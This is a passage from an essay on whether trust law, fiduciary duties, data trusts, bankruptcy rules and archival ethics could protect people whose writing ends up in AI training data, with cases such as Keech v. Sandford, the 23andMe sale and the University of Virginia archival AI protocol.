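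Moore's situation is closer to hers, since he did not know what Golde was doing. But his surviving claim depended on Golde being his doctor, and a crawler's operator is a stranger to her. Somebody who describes her symptoms to a chatbot has at least some relationship with the company that runs it, and might ask what else the company wants the conversation for, but that relationship involves much less trust than a patient places in a surgeon. Unjust enrichment might help people who knowingly work with a developer for years, as the Canavan families did with Matalon. However, the judge emphasized the families' active collaboration, so the ruling offers little to someone who only wrote a web page.

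Volunteers also have a little power that the nurse lacks. A biobank needs its participants to stay, answer questionnaires and let it follow their records, so it has reason to worry when even a few hundred of them think about leaving. It also has most of their addresses, so it can write to them after a leak. A developer that trained on crawled pages usually has no list of the people in them and could not do the same. Some who object can block its crawler from their websites, but it already has the pages it copied.

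## Data trusts and the duties of a trustee

UK Biobank's volunteers had no contract with the hospitals that misused their data, so they depended on the charity to act for them. Trust law developed to protect people in a similar position. In medieval England, a landowner going on crusade might transfer his land to a friend to hold for his family. If the friend kept it for himself, the ordinary courts could not help the family, because the friend was now the legal owner. The Lord Chancellor's court began to make such friends keep their word. The beneficiary of a trust can still sue the trustee without having signed anything.

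Several writers have proposed data trusts, mostly for people who deliberately give data, or rights over data, to a trustee. The developer whose crawler copied the nurse's interview is a harder case, because she never entrusted the developer with anything.

### What a trustee owes

A trustee's main duty is loyalty. Under the Iowa Trust Code's *Duty of loyalty* section, a trustee must run the trust solely in the interest of its beneficiaries. An affected beneficiary can cancel a transaction that involves a material conflict between the trustee's duties and personal interests, unless the terms of the trust expressly allowed it, the beneficiary agreed to it, or a court approved it after notifying the people concerned.

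A trustee with several beneficiaries must also be impartial, giving fair weight to each one's interests. A trustee who holds a house for a widow during her life, and then for her children, can't let it fall down to save the widow money. A data trustee would face such conflicts all the time, for example between a patient who wants as much research as possible into her illness and another who mostly fears exposure.

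*Article 8* of the Massachusetts trust code also requires trustees to administer the trust prudently, protect its property, keep records, and inform and report to beneficiaries. Prudence means using reasonable care, skill and caution. CALI's textbook chapter *Duty to Account and Inform* explains that trustees must keep accounts because beneficiaries can hold a trustee accountable only if they know what the trustee is supposed to do and has done.

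The rule on profit is strict enough to apply even when the beneficiary could not have had the benefit. In Keech v. Sandford (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. Before it expired, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he could not enforce a lease against someone so young, and the trustee then took the new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor did not accuse him of fraud, but ordered him to transfer the lease to the child and account for the profits. He acknowledged that it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease", but reasoned that if trustees could benefit from a landlord's refusal, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries.

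The UK Supreme Court declined to soften this rule in Rukhadze v Recovery Partners (2025). Several senior people had taken for themselves their firms' opportunity to help a dead businessman's family recover his assets. They argued that they should keep any profit they could have made lawfully, for instance by resigning first. All seven judges rejected the appeal. The leading judgment treats such profits as belonging to the firm from the moment they arise. Macfarlanes' *Supreme Court affirms test for account of profits*, a law firm's note on the case, reports that the trial court had let the defendants keep 25% as an allowance for their time and skill. It adds that a fiduciary is liable even if the other party would have consented if asked, or could not have used the opportunity itself.

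If an AI developer held the nurse's interview as her trustee, it would owe her whatever it had earned from the interview, less an allowance for its own work, even though she was never going to build a language model herself. The allowance would presumably be very large, and nobody knows how to calculate what one transcript earned. A trust can avoid the problem by authorising a fee in advance, since a loyal trustee can still be paid.

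### What a court can do about a bad trustee

Utah Code's *Liability of Trustees and Rights of Persons Dealing with Trustee* (2025) lists typical remedies. A court can order the trustee to produce accounts, stop a planned breach, cut the trustee's pay, or replace the trustee. A trustee who breaks the terms owes the beneficiaries what the trust lost or what the trustee gained, whichever is greater.

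Beneficiaries can also trace trust property, which means following it into whatever the trustee exchanged it for. *In trust, data* (Porcaro, 2021) gives the example of a trustee who wrongly spends $10,000 of trust money on land and sells it for $15,000. The $5,000 profit belongs to the beneficiary, who doesn't have to show that she was harmed.

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, suggests using this remedy to strengthen data licences. The organisation that receives a dataset would become its trustee, and the supplier would be the beneficiary. If the recipient trained a model without permission, the supplier could claim the model or have it retrained without the data. This would be a powerful threat, though Porcaro concedes that it would fail against someone who bought the model in good faith, without knowing of the trust. It would also stretch the rules on mixed property. When a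 trustee buys shares with $10 of trust money and $90 of his own, the beneficiary can claim a tenth of them, but no comparable fraction of a model can be traced to a dataset.

### Pooling rights in a bottom-up trust

Delacroix and Lawrence proposed in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019) that people pool their legal rights over data and let a professional exercise them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation what it holds about them, have some of it deleted, and move some of it elsewhere. Few people use these rights, and some large organisations told researchers that they had never received an access request.

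A person would first choose a trust whose terms she liked. One trust might favour medical research, another might seek the best financial return, and a third might share as little data as possible. She would then place her data rights in the trust, making her both a settlor (someone who sets up a trust by putting something into it) and a beneficiary. An independent trustee would exercise those rights on behalf of all members collectively. For example, the trustee could negotiate terms with a social media company, and withdraw members' data if the company broke those terms. A member who changed her mind could leave and join a different trust.

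A data trust might run servers or only set policy, and members might keep their data at home. A trust for supermarket loyalty card data could agree in advance to let medical researchers study what its members buy. The researchers would learn more about diets from these records than from people's recollections.

A report that the Open Data Institute commissioned in 2019 rejected the legal basis for data trusts, claiming that data cannot be the kind of property a trust requires. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights. A trustee with a bank account holds a right to payment from the bank, not any particular coins, and English courts have accepted trusts even of non-transferable contractual rights. Some rights are too personal to be held in trust, as a Canadian court found with a licence to practise dentistry. Porcaro thinks that, at least in American law, a particular database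 on a particular server can usually count as trust property, and worries more that a trustee can't do much with data that anyone can get elsewhere.

The reply about rights seems correct, but it means that a trust can do only what the rights placed in it allow. Under the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit body to complain or go to court for them. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge that this provision does not cover the rights of access, deletion and transfer, so their plan needs new legislation. California already lets people appoint an agent to send deletion requests, and the non-profit Consumer Reports has built an app that sends them.

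The rights are also weakest in AI training. The right to move data covers only data that a person gave the organisation, and only if the organisation relies on her consent or a contract with her. The nurse gave the developer nothing and has no contract with it. A trust of nurses could ask the developer what data it held about them and object to the use of that data, but could not make the developer transfer the interviews to the trust.

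### A public trust for training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a single national trust, run for the public. One person who withholds her data from a developer has no bargaining power, because a few documents make no noticeable difference to a large model, but a trust that controlled most of the good data would have plenty. It would cover material from the web and the judgments of workers paid to compare models' answers. Its board would report to the legislature but have independence similar to a central bank's.

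The trust would crawl the web itself, document the data it collected, and license that data to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. Royalties from an image generator might fund grants to artists. The authors compare this with a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs that supports musicians. They favor royalties partly because the sums would grow as models replaced more paid work. Unlike some later settlements and schemes, the trust would not pay individual contributors for each document.

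Data trusts don't work if developers scrape the web themselves. Chan and colleagues would not ban scraping, because researchers and archivists depend on it. They instead look for ways to check that a developer has kept a promise to use only the trust's data.

They first suggest planting secret pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) in the dataset, where *xᵢ* is a prompt and *yᵢ* is a response that other models would be unlikely to give. If the developer's model responds to *xᵢ* with *yᵢ*, it has probably trained on the trust's data. To show that the model trained on nothing else, the developer would also hand over snapshots of its weights from different stages of training, with a record of the data used between them. The trust would repeat the training between selected snapshots and check that it produced nearly the same weights. It would also test that the first snapshot was random, in case the developer had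 started from a model it had secretly trained on other data. When the model was deployed, a cloud company could confirm that its weights were the ones the trust had approved.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether any method of planting pairs would meet all their requirements, and that no known way of choosing snapshots guarantees that cheating will be caught. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and shows nobody the final weights, the trust can do very little. Developers would also need a reason to take part, such as a legal requirement or a consumer label like Fair Trade. The trust might come under the influence of the companies it licensed, or of a government that wanted data for its intelligence services. Its bargaining power would shrink if models learned to produce good training data themselves, which Chan and colleagues see as a reason to set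 up the trust early.

Like the developer, the trust would copy the nurse's interview without asking for her consent. Under one option in the proposal, the government would order technology companies to transfer their users' data to the trust. She might still be better off, because the trust would know which developers had received the interview and could pass on a request to delete it. At present she can't find out who has a copy. But the trustees would owe their loyalty to the public, so they could put the public's interests ahead of her wishes about the interview.

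### What the pilots achieved

Trials so far have been much more modest than either proposal. In 2019 the Open Data Institute, working with the British government, reported on three pilots, which covered city data in the London borough of Greenwich, food waste, and images and sounds that could help stop illegal wildlife trade. The institute found organisations that wanted a neutral body to look after shared data, and the pilots produced some designs, but they did not set up a working legal trust.

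Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs proposed a "civic data trust" in 2018 to answer privacy complaints about the district it wanted to build in Toronto. According to van der Sloot and Keymolen's *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?*, people feared that Google would influence who sat on the board. Sidewalk Labs dropped the trust in 2019 and the whole project in 2020. The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped lead, later backed three British pilots: one in the Devon town of Brixham, one connected with a Scottish study of children, and one on family doctors' records. Much of the pilots' work was preparatory, such as asking patients who had opted out of sharing their records what they would want from a trust.

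UK Biobank, which Van der Sloot and Keymolen also count as an early data trust, fits the term poorly because it owns its database and its volunteers have not pooled any legal rights for a trustee to use. Porcaro describes a better example. The Structural Genomics Consortium, a research body, supplies laboratory reagents to scientists on condition that they hold the reagents as trustees. The scientists must not seek patents on what they do with the reagents, and if they obtain any, the consortium can claim the rights and make them freely available. The consortium values the arrangement partly because it encourages good habits. Its trustees, however, asked for the material and accepted the terms. Writing in 2023, Chan and colleagues knew of no trust for AI training data.

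### Can a developer owe duties for data nobody gave it?

Lilian Edwards, the legal scholar who coined the term "data trust" in 2004, wanted the law to assume a trust whenever people share personal data with a company. The company would be the trustee even without its consent. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company that collects data for profit cannot offer undivided loyalty, and they suspect that Edwards mainly needed the idea to justify a tax on data collectors. Edwards's trust also would not bind the developer in the nurse's case, because she shared her interview with a university. To make the developer her custodian, the law would have to impose duties on a stranger, as it does in a few situations.

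A court can impose a constructive trust regardless of what anybody intended. The trustee in Keech had to hold the new lease for the child even though the landlord had granted it to him personally. Judges have also said that a thief holds stolen money on trust for its owner, and a developer that took its data from a pirate library might look a little like the thief. But a constructive trust must attach to some property, and the English Court of Appeal observed in 2014 that the law had never treated information itself as property, though it did protect rights such as copyright. The argument also depends on the developer having done something wrong. If copying a public web page was lawful, a court has no obvious reason to take anything away from the developer.

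Even a successful claim might not produce a custodian. American courts mostly use the constructive trust to make someone hand property over, after which the relationship ends. The nurse might get a payment or a deletion, but not a trustee who would look after the interview for years and send her reports.

The law of confidence offers her a better argument, because it can bind a stranger without treating information as property. In a case about a former British spy's memoirs, Lord Goff gave the example of a private diary dropped in the street. A passer-by who picks it up, and can see what it is, must keep its contents confidential. Canada's Supreme Court went further in LAC Minerals v. Corona (1989). A mining company had used what a smaller firm told it in confidence to buy neighbouring land, and the court made it give up the land. The remedy therefore reached something valuable that the company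 had obtained by using the information, and a trained model is roughly the same kind of thing.

Suppose a crawler collected one of the UK Biobank files that researchers carelessly posted on GitHub. A developer that noticed hundreds of thousands of coded diagnoses in its training data would find it hard to argue that it had no duty to anyone. The duty would arise only if the developer knew, or had reason to know, what it had, and collecting a file with a crawler doesn't show that it did. But developers do search their datasets for personal information, and after a warning from UK Biobank they would struggle to claim they didn't know. The nurse's interview is different because the university published it with her permission. Her sister's illness may be private in the ordinary sense, but anyone can read about it in the interview.

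Under a 1982 English case about a gold bracelet that a passenger found in an airport lounge, a finder must take reasonable steps to let the owner know and must look after the item in the meantime. An involuntary bailee, such as a householder who gets a parcel meant for next door, has lighter duties. He must not deliberately damage the parcel, but he does not have to go to much trouble over it because he never asked for it.

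A developer is more like the finder than the householder, because it sent the crawler out to collect pages. Finders' duties would also suit training data quite well. The developer would have to tell people what it holds, if it can reach them at reasonable cost, and keep the data safe. But the nurse, unlike the owner of the bracelet, has lost nothing that she needs back. English law is unhelpful too, because bailment depends on possession. In the 2014 case, a firm that managed a publisher's subscriber database wanted to keep it until the publisher paid its bill. The court refused, because nobody can possess a database in the way that a garage possesses a car. A 2025 statute lets English courts recognise some digital things as property, but the law reformers behind it mainly had in mind crypto-tokens, which, unlike ordinary files, only one person can control at a time.

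The broadest argument is that power over people creates duties towards them. Van der Sloot and Keymolen count it as an advantage of trust-based rules that they can apply wherever an organisation has power through data, even if the data isn't personal. They cite a test under which a relationship is fiduciary if the weaker party needs help to achieve something society values, the stronger party presents itself as able to help, the weaker party can't easily check what the stronger one does, and the stronger one can harm her by acting alone. A person who asks a chatbot about her symptoms arguably meets all four conditions. The nurse meets only the last two, since she can't see what the developer does with her interview and its model might repeat it to a stranger. She doesn't meet the first two because she never sought the developer's help and was never offered any.

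Power alone seems to justify duties of care more easily than duties of loyalty. A driver has power over pedestrians and must take care not to hit them, but may drive wherever he likes for his own benefit. Similarly, a controller has duties under data protection law but still chooses its own purposes. So a developer that scraped the interview could reasonably owe the nurse security, honest answers and a way to object. The developer would have to give up its profits or put her interests first only if it had promised to or a new law required it.

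### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies should be "information fiduciaries" for their users. People depend on these companies, reveal a lot to them and can't see what they do, much as patients depend on doctors. Balkin would therefore forbid companies from using their users' information against them. India's 2023 data protection law borrows the term, calling organisations that control data "data fiduciaries", although most of their duties are ordinary data protection ones.

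Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Its directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who may want it to collect more data and keep users online for longer. Doctors can have conflicts of interest too, but their ordinary business is treating patients, while an internet company's "bread and butter", as van der Sloot and Keymolen put it, is processing data.

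Balkin answers that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute created duties to users, shareholders could not demand that directors break them, just as they cannot demand that directors ignore the minimum wage. This answer works well for a rule against manipulating users or betraying their confidences, but less well for the full duty in Keech, which would stop the company from making any unauthorised profit from its position. Balkin seems to see this, since he wants the obligations to be "not too broad" so that companies can still earn money from data. Delacroix and Lawrence treat this as an admission that the conflict remains, and compare the result to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

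The duties Balkin describes are probably better understood as special duties of care and confidence. They might be well worth having, since conversations with a chatbot can reveal more than a search history. For people who, like the nurse, have no relationship with the company, Balkin turns to the law of nuisance, which covers harms such as smoke drifting from a factory. He would make companies pay for the harm their algorithms cause. Delacroix and Lawrence doubt that anyone could put a price on that harm. They would resolve the conflict of interest by giving the duty of loyalty to an independent trustee, who would bargain with the company.

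### Whether trusts weaken individual control

An independent trustee removes one conflict of interest, but members give up some control. Van der Sloot and Keymolen warn that a trust cannot negotiate separately for every member, so it will sort people into groups and make compromises that some of them dislike. They also expect data trusts to lead companies to process more data. Companies would then have good reason to promote friendly trusts or seek seats on their boards. If a trust gave outsiders only aggregated data, members might lose their data protection rights over it. Governments might also use a vague duty of loyalty as an excuse for not passing clear rules.

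Delacroix and Lawrence would say that the control people have now is mostly fictional. Hardly anyone reads the terms they accept, and van der Sloot and Keymolen themselves estimate that about 5,000 organisations process an average person's data. Choosing one trust, with the freedom to leave it, may give a person more influence than clicking "agree" 5,000 times. As a safeguard, van der Sloot and Keymolen suggest that the trust ask members again before each new use. That would preserve individual consent but bring back much of the work the trust was supposed to take over.

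The case for trusts is weaker for people who never choose one. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that only people who already understand data would join, and consider enrolling everyone else in a publicly funded default trust, as some countries do with pensions. They admit that this is paternalistic and that people would need to be able to leave easily. Porcaro raises a problem that opting out would not solve. If patients with a chronic illness let a company build a predictive model from their records, an insurer or employer might use it against other people with the same illness, including some who refused to take part, and the trustee would owe those people no duty.

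### The 23andMe bankruptcy

The American company 23andMe sold DNA tests to about 15 million people, who sent in saliva samples and received reports on their ancestry and health. Hackers obtained information about nearly 7 million of them in 2023. On 23 March 2025 the company filed for bankruptcy protection in Missouri and put itself up for sale. The most interesting asset for sale was its customers' genetic data. The company had told customers in its privacy statement that it might sell or transfer their information in a bankruptcy.

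If a bankrupt company's sale of personal information would break its own privacy policy, American law requires the court to consider the sale with the help of a consumer privacy ombudsman. In 23andMe's bankruptcy, the court appointed the law professor Neil Richards. In May the drug company Regeneron won an auction with a bid of $256 million. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop any sale of genetic data without customers' express consent. The court allowed another round of bidding, and TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. The judge approved the sale on 27 June over California's objection, and it closed on 14 July.

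TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policies and to let customers delete their data or withdraw from research at any time. It also agreed to email customers before the sale closed, offer them two years of identity theft monitoring, and set up a privacy advisory board. If it sold the genetic data or went bankrupt itself, the data could go only to an American buyer that accepted the same policies. By June, about 1.9 million customers had already asked 23andMe to delete their data.

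If 23andMe had held its customers' data on trust, its creditors would have received only the bare legal title in the bankruptcy, with no claim on the customers' beneficial interest. A court could have appointed a new trustee, who would have had to follow the original terms. Customers could have enforced those terms themselves, without relying on state officials or a buyer's promises. The company could still have auctioned its laboratories, its brand and the rest of the business. Nobody can say how much of the $305 million sale price the creditors would have lost, because it covered the business as a whole.

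The trust would have had to be real, and to exist well before the company was in trouble. A court would have asked whether 23andMe kept the data separate and gave up the freedom to use it as its own. But selling drug companies access to the data was part of its business. In 2023, GSK agreed to pay $20 million for a year's access. Under the rule in Keech, 23andMe could have kept that money only if the terms of the trust allowed it. Investors might have been much less interested in a company under that restriction. If 23andMe had rushed the data into a trust when bankruptcy was near, creditors could have asked the court to undo the transfer.

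A trust would also have needed money for storage and security after the company failed. Porcaro proposes a "living will" for digital projects, in which a trustee looks for a new steward if the original organisation closes. A trustee with no endowment might well have ended up negotiating with TTAM. The trust also would not automatically have protected customers' relatives, whose DNA the data partly describes. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest a family trust for this purpose, in which a person entrusts her genome for the benefit of her children or other relatives.

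If an AI developer went bankrupt, its chat logs and training data could be sold in a similar auction. Its users could rely on the privacy policy and perhaps on an ombudsman to argue for them. The nurse would have neither, because the American rule covers only personal information that people gave a company to get a product or service, and the developer got her interview through a crawler.

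## Archives and requests for AI training data

The nurse never dealt with the developer, but she gave her interview to a university, whose archivists have long-standing rules about what they owe her. Archives keep letters, photographs, office files, taped interviews and other records for people to consult, and many of these records exist nowhere else. When Leo Lo became the University of Virginia's librarian in 2025, Lo learned that AI companies were running out of open material on the web and had started asking research libraries for their archives, according to UVA Library's *Joining Forces*. Lo wrote rules for answering these requests, and archivists have been arguing about them since.

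### What archivists owe

Provenance is especially important to archivists. A library shelves books by subject, but an archive keeps the papers of one person or office together, because a letter is better evidence when a reader can see who kept it and what it was replying to. If someone removes the remark about the colleague's drinking from the nurse's transcript, a reader can no longer tell that it is one person's recollection.

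People who give papers to an archive usually sign a deed of gift, which transfers the papers and sets conditions on them. A donor might close her letters for thirty years, or let scholars read them only under supervision. The archive then owns the letters but, as their custodian, has to follow her terms.

Archivists should also expand access to records, under the Society of American Archivists' *SAA Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics*. The 2011 version called for the widest possible access, subject to statutes, donor contracts and privacy. The society warns that its principles sometimes conflict and that it has not ranked them, which leaves a good deal to the judgment of the archivist handling an AI company's request.

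Archivists owe some duties to people who never gave the archive anything. They restrict records that would expose the private lives of people named in them. Lo points out that, under the society's code, they also should not circulate material that a community has designated as culturally sensitive unless that community expressly permits it. Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, a non-profit that promotes wide access to writers' work, has advised on collections so sensitive that letting anyone read them could physically endanger living people.

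Archives cannot always keep a written promise to restrict access. In Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101*, Hansen recalls that litigation forced Boston College to release embargoed records about violence in Northern Ireland, and that a Michigan appeals court ordered a university library to open papers it had promised to keep closed, because they were public records.

Archivists have borrowed the principle of reversibility from conservators, who repair damaged objects. A conservator mends a torn letter with water-soluble paste so that a successor with better methods can undo the repair. Lo has extended this principle to AI training, and much of the later dispute is over whether it fits.

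The Society of American Archivists calls the profession's code aspirational and has no means of enforcing it, although some members complained that the 2005 version had lost its "teeth". A donor can sue over a broken deed of gift, but the nurse's colleague, whom the transcript describes without his agreement, would have to rely on privacy law or the archivist's conscience.

### What machine learning could learn from archives

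The comparison between archives and training data predates the current requests. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) argued that machine learning researchers were collecting data about people with few rules, while archivists had spent generations working out how to do it. They placed collection methods on a scale from "laissez-faire", where a crawler takes whatever is available, to "interventionist", where trained staff decide what belongs.

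Their case study was WebText, the dataset on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2. It held about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. Reddit's voters, a narrow slice of the public, had therefore unknowingly chosen the material. At the Hoover Archives in California, by contrast, a committee sets the mission and collecting policy. Curators then judge whether each collection fits these, how rare it is and whether its origin is authentic, and staff who process it may still discard items for privacy reasons. They record these decisions as well as the contents.

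Jo and Gebru drew lessons from archives about inclusivity, consent, power, transparency, and ethics and privacy. A dataset could have a public mission statement, so that researchers start from what they need rather than what is easy to download. Contributors could mark items as sensitive and limit their circulation, as Indigenous communities do with Mukurtu, a system for managing their own collections. Smaller institutions could share costs through consortia, although library consortia have struggled with bureaucracy and unequal power. Data collection could also become a profession, with a code of ethics and a body outside the collectors' employers that might expel them.

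The last suggestion depends on expulsion being a real threat. Jo and Gebru cite membership rules and ethics panels in archival organisations, but the largest American archivists' society says it cannot enforce its code of ethics. Archivists probably behave well more because of their training, their colleagues and the fear of losing donors, and that fear doesn't apply to an AI developer that collects data from strangers.

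### The offer of free scanning

Most archives have far more paper and tape than they can afford to digitise. AI companies usually offer to pay for the scanning and want the data for training in return, as Lo explained in an interview excerpted in beSpacific's *Archiving with AI*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had donated $50 million that year to a group of research institutions, including Oxford's Bodleian Library, which was digitising rare texts and using AI to help transcribe them. When OpenAI approached the Boston Public Library, the library made clear that anything it digitised would be for everyone.

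Lo worries about two kinds of agreement. In one, the company openly asks for training rights, and a library with a large backlog trades something of lasting value for a one-time payment. In the other, nobody mentions AI, but a standard scanning contract lets the company keep copies and use them as it likes, so the library has given away training rights before it "ships the boxes".

### The Virginia protocol

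*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) sorts AI projects by whether an archive could later reverse its decision to allow them. Under the protocol, archives should generally allow retrieval-based systems, which look up stored documents when a user asks a question, and refuse to let developers train general-purpose models on their collections.

A retrieval-based system leaves the documents under the archive's control. In a common design, software divides each transcript into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It converts a user's question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and passes the text of those passages to a language model, which writes an answer with references. If the nurse closes her interview, an archivist deletes its passages from the index, and later answers cannot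 draw on them.

Under the protocol, each of those references must identify the collection, the item and the organisation that holds it, include a link, and where possible point to a page or a moment in a recording. If the system cannot supply a reference, it should decline to answer or give only the part it can support. Lo's *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit* (2026) relaxes these requirements for boxes that nobody has catalogued item by item: staff may use AI to describe the material internally, provided an archivist checks the results before release.

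Vendors don't always make clear which kind of system they are selling, so the toolkit asks reviewers to check whether a tool sends material to a server the archive does not control, whether the vendor's terms let it train on uploads, and whether anyone could remove the material afterwards. If any answer is worrying or missing, the reviewer treats the request as one for training.

A developer that wants to train must show that it can trace outputs to individual items and give the archive an enforceable right to stop further use. The archive may also seek payment, help with scanning, or a share of revenue. These would mainly benefit the archive, and the nurse would gain only indirectly.

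The protocol's detailed terms are less ambitious than its principles. It asserts a "Right to Stop" that includes demanding the destruction of a model, but concedes that a company is unlikely to destroy a large model that draws on many sources. In that case, the archive would settle for having the company keep its material out of new training runs and remove it from search indexes. The protocol treats destruction as a normal term only for a narrow model built mainly from the archive's own collections. The archive would usually check compliance through written reports and signed assurances, much as UK Biobank had relied on its researchers' promises.

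Under the toolkit, new deeds of gift would include a clause on AI, and archives would by default refuse training on material covered by the thousands of older deeds that don't mention AI. An archive needs no new consent to refuse, and a lawyer should review phrases such as "any educational purpose" before anyone reads them as permission. For Indigenous material, reviewers should also consult the community, in line with the CARE principles.

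The protocol excludes material on deposit, which an archive holds but somebody else owns. This is odd for a document about custody, since a deposit is the clearest case of an archive looking after someone else's property. Presumably the owner has to decide on requests for that material.

The protocol's core rule in January was "No access without control". Lo's April essay, *Memory Without Origin*, words it as "no access without accountability", and a later summary from the University of Virginia (2026) lists institutional accountability, instead of institutional control, as the protocol's third main principle. The summary's practical demands are much the same, including traceable sources and a presumption against broad commercial training. Lo defines accountability as the continuing ability to act for donors and communities, which an archive can hardly have without some control. Tulane's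 dean of libraries used the older wording when announcing that Tulane had joined Lo's wider initiative, according to The Tulane Hullabaloo.

### The Statement of Shared Practice

That initiative is the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), which took effect on 3 April. Lo coordinates it, and it followed a meeting attended by people from more than 42 institutions. Libraries that sign make six commitments about new requests for archival and special collections:

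- They classify each request as retrieval, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), general training or evaluation, and ask how the requester will stay within that category.
- They treat money for digitisation and rights to train as separate agreements.
- They find out whether a system can link its outputs to its sources, and whether anyone can remove the library's material from it.
- They prefer retrieval-based systems and other methods that leave the material under their control.
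- They apply a presumption against broad commercial training where provenance and real control are not realistic.
- They contribute to a confidential ledger of the kinds of request they receive and the general terms on offer, leaving out prices.

The ledger may prove the most useful of these. An AI company knows what terms every library has accepted, while each library knows only its own. But each library decides what to report, and if an entry leaves out the price, other libraries can't use it to judge whether an offer is good.

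Separating the two agreements lets a library see what it is giving up in exchange for the scanning, but the company may then no longer want to pay for it. If the library puts the scans online for everyone, as Boston intended, a developer may not need the library's permission to get them. Boston's condition stops a company from monopolising the collection but does little to control training.

The AI Statement of Shared Practice is voluntary and creates no legal contract. According to UVA Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice*, there are no penalties for imperfect compliance. A library that signs may still approve any request, and may withdraw from the statement by written notice. The commitments do not affect agreements the library made before signing. The commitments expire on 3 April 2027 unless the participants renew them, and the participants are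 due to meet by February to decide.

The founding signatories were the libraries of twelve American universities: Virginia, Duke, Florida State, Northwestern, Oklahoma State, Rice, Tulane, Florida, Rochester, Wisconsin-Madison, Wayne State, and Washington University in St Louis, which had won the Catalona case. Rare Book School (2026), which teaches the history of books and manuscripts, had endorsed the protocol itself in February.

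### Access or stewardship

Librarians normally lend without asking why, but Lo argues that a request to train a model calls for a different kind of decision. An archivist should let a reader see a letter unless there is some identifiable harm, but an archive needs a positive reason to do something permanent to a collection. Lo counts training as permanent, like disposing of papers or returning them to the community they came from, because no later archivist can remove the material from the model.

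Hansen objects that archives have never demanded this power over other uses. If a historian quotes a letter in a book, the archive cannot recall the book if it later dislikes the argument. Opening a record to the public is also permanent in practice, since readers remember it and make copies. So irreversibility alone does not distinguish training from what archives already allow.

Lo could make better arguments. Readers of the historian's book can follow a footnote to the letter and dispute the interpretation, but readers of a chatbot's answer may not know that a letter was involved. The archive also makes a bulk transfer itself, under a contract it can refuse. It has to check whether the donor's terms allow the transfer, as a trustee would before selling trust property. Someone who donated an interview in the 1970s agreed to let people read it, and perhaps even to let them base a ballet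 on it, but could not have imagined a language model.

Lo overstates how permanent training is. Developers replace their models often and keep the datasets to train the next ones. A right to stop would keep the nurse's interview out of later models even if the current one stayed in use, and the protocol's terms for large models depend on this. Training is closest to permanent when a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

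### Tracing an answer to a document

The protocol requires a developer to trace a model's outputs to particular items in the archive. With retrieval this is fairly simple, because the software records which passages it gave the model. With training, the clearest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the interview, and compare the results.

Suppose the penalty for a certain answer (−log *p*, which training is meant to lower) is 20.0 when the model is trained with the interview and 20.3 when it is trained without it. The interview has then made the answer about 1.35 times as likely, since *e*^0.3 is about 1.35. But retraining the model for every document would be far too expensive, and two runs can differ slightly by chance.

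Researchers therefore estimate the effect. Hansen mentions three methods. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one document counted slightly more in training. Data Shapley values average a document's contribution over many possible versions of the dataset. TracIn uses snapshots of the model saved during training. At each snapshot *t*, it calculates the direction in which the interview pushes the weights and the direction in which the answer would push them, then adds up how well they agree:

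influence ≈ Σₜ *ηₜ* (*gₜ*(interview) · *gₜ*(answer))

Here *g* contains the slope of the penalty for each weight, and *η* is the size of the training step. A positive total suggests that training on the interview made the answer more likely.

This is useful to engineers, but it does not identify a source in the archivist's sense. An answer about hospital conditions may draw slightly on thousands of documents. A high score also does not show that the interview supports the claim, because the nurse may have said the opposite in similar words.

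Hansen and Lo agree about this limit but draw opposite conclusions. Hansen argues that a condition nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and that the protocol already has a workable standard for citations in retrieval. Lo answers that an irreversible act calls for a higher standard than present technology can meet, and that archives should decline requests from anyone who can't meet it. Lo would revise the rule if tracing improves.

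Hansen is right that it is a ban in practice. Paul Keller agrees in Open Future's *Beyond Control and Compensation* (2026), although he favours some conditions on access. The statement's "presumption against approval" is a more candid description. A ban can be justified, though, and Lo's case for this one rests on what archives owe their donors. Better attribution software would not settle whether the nurse agreed to be in the model.

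### Whether restriction would close collections

Hansen also objects to archives asking users who they are and what they plan to do, which librarians have long resisted. A state university that does this may also face problems under free speech law. If someone fakes a recording from an oral history, laws on fraud, defamation and the use of a person's likeness can be used against them. These laws protect the nurse better than her dead sister, and the archive may be the only one left to protect the sister's privacy.

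Lo insists that readers keep their freedom to read, download, cite and build on collections "without restriction", but the toolkit's template agreement forbids researchers to use the material for training beyond an approved scope. Hansen's criticism holds up well on this point. A student who wanted to train a small model on old letters would have to submit a plan, and would not have a large company's lawyers to negotiate with the archive.

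He also warns that archives may start keeping material closed because it is worth more that way. A company has little reason to pay for scans that anyone can download. Lo denies that accountability means market leverage, but under the protocol archives should seek more where their material gives a developer "a significant competitive advantage". An older code of the Society of American Archivists said that archivists should not profit from their privileged access to records, a milder version of the rule in Keech. An archive that spends licence fees on preservation does not enrich anyone personally, but it does gain a financial reason to deny the public access to material it can license to paying customers.

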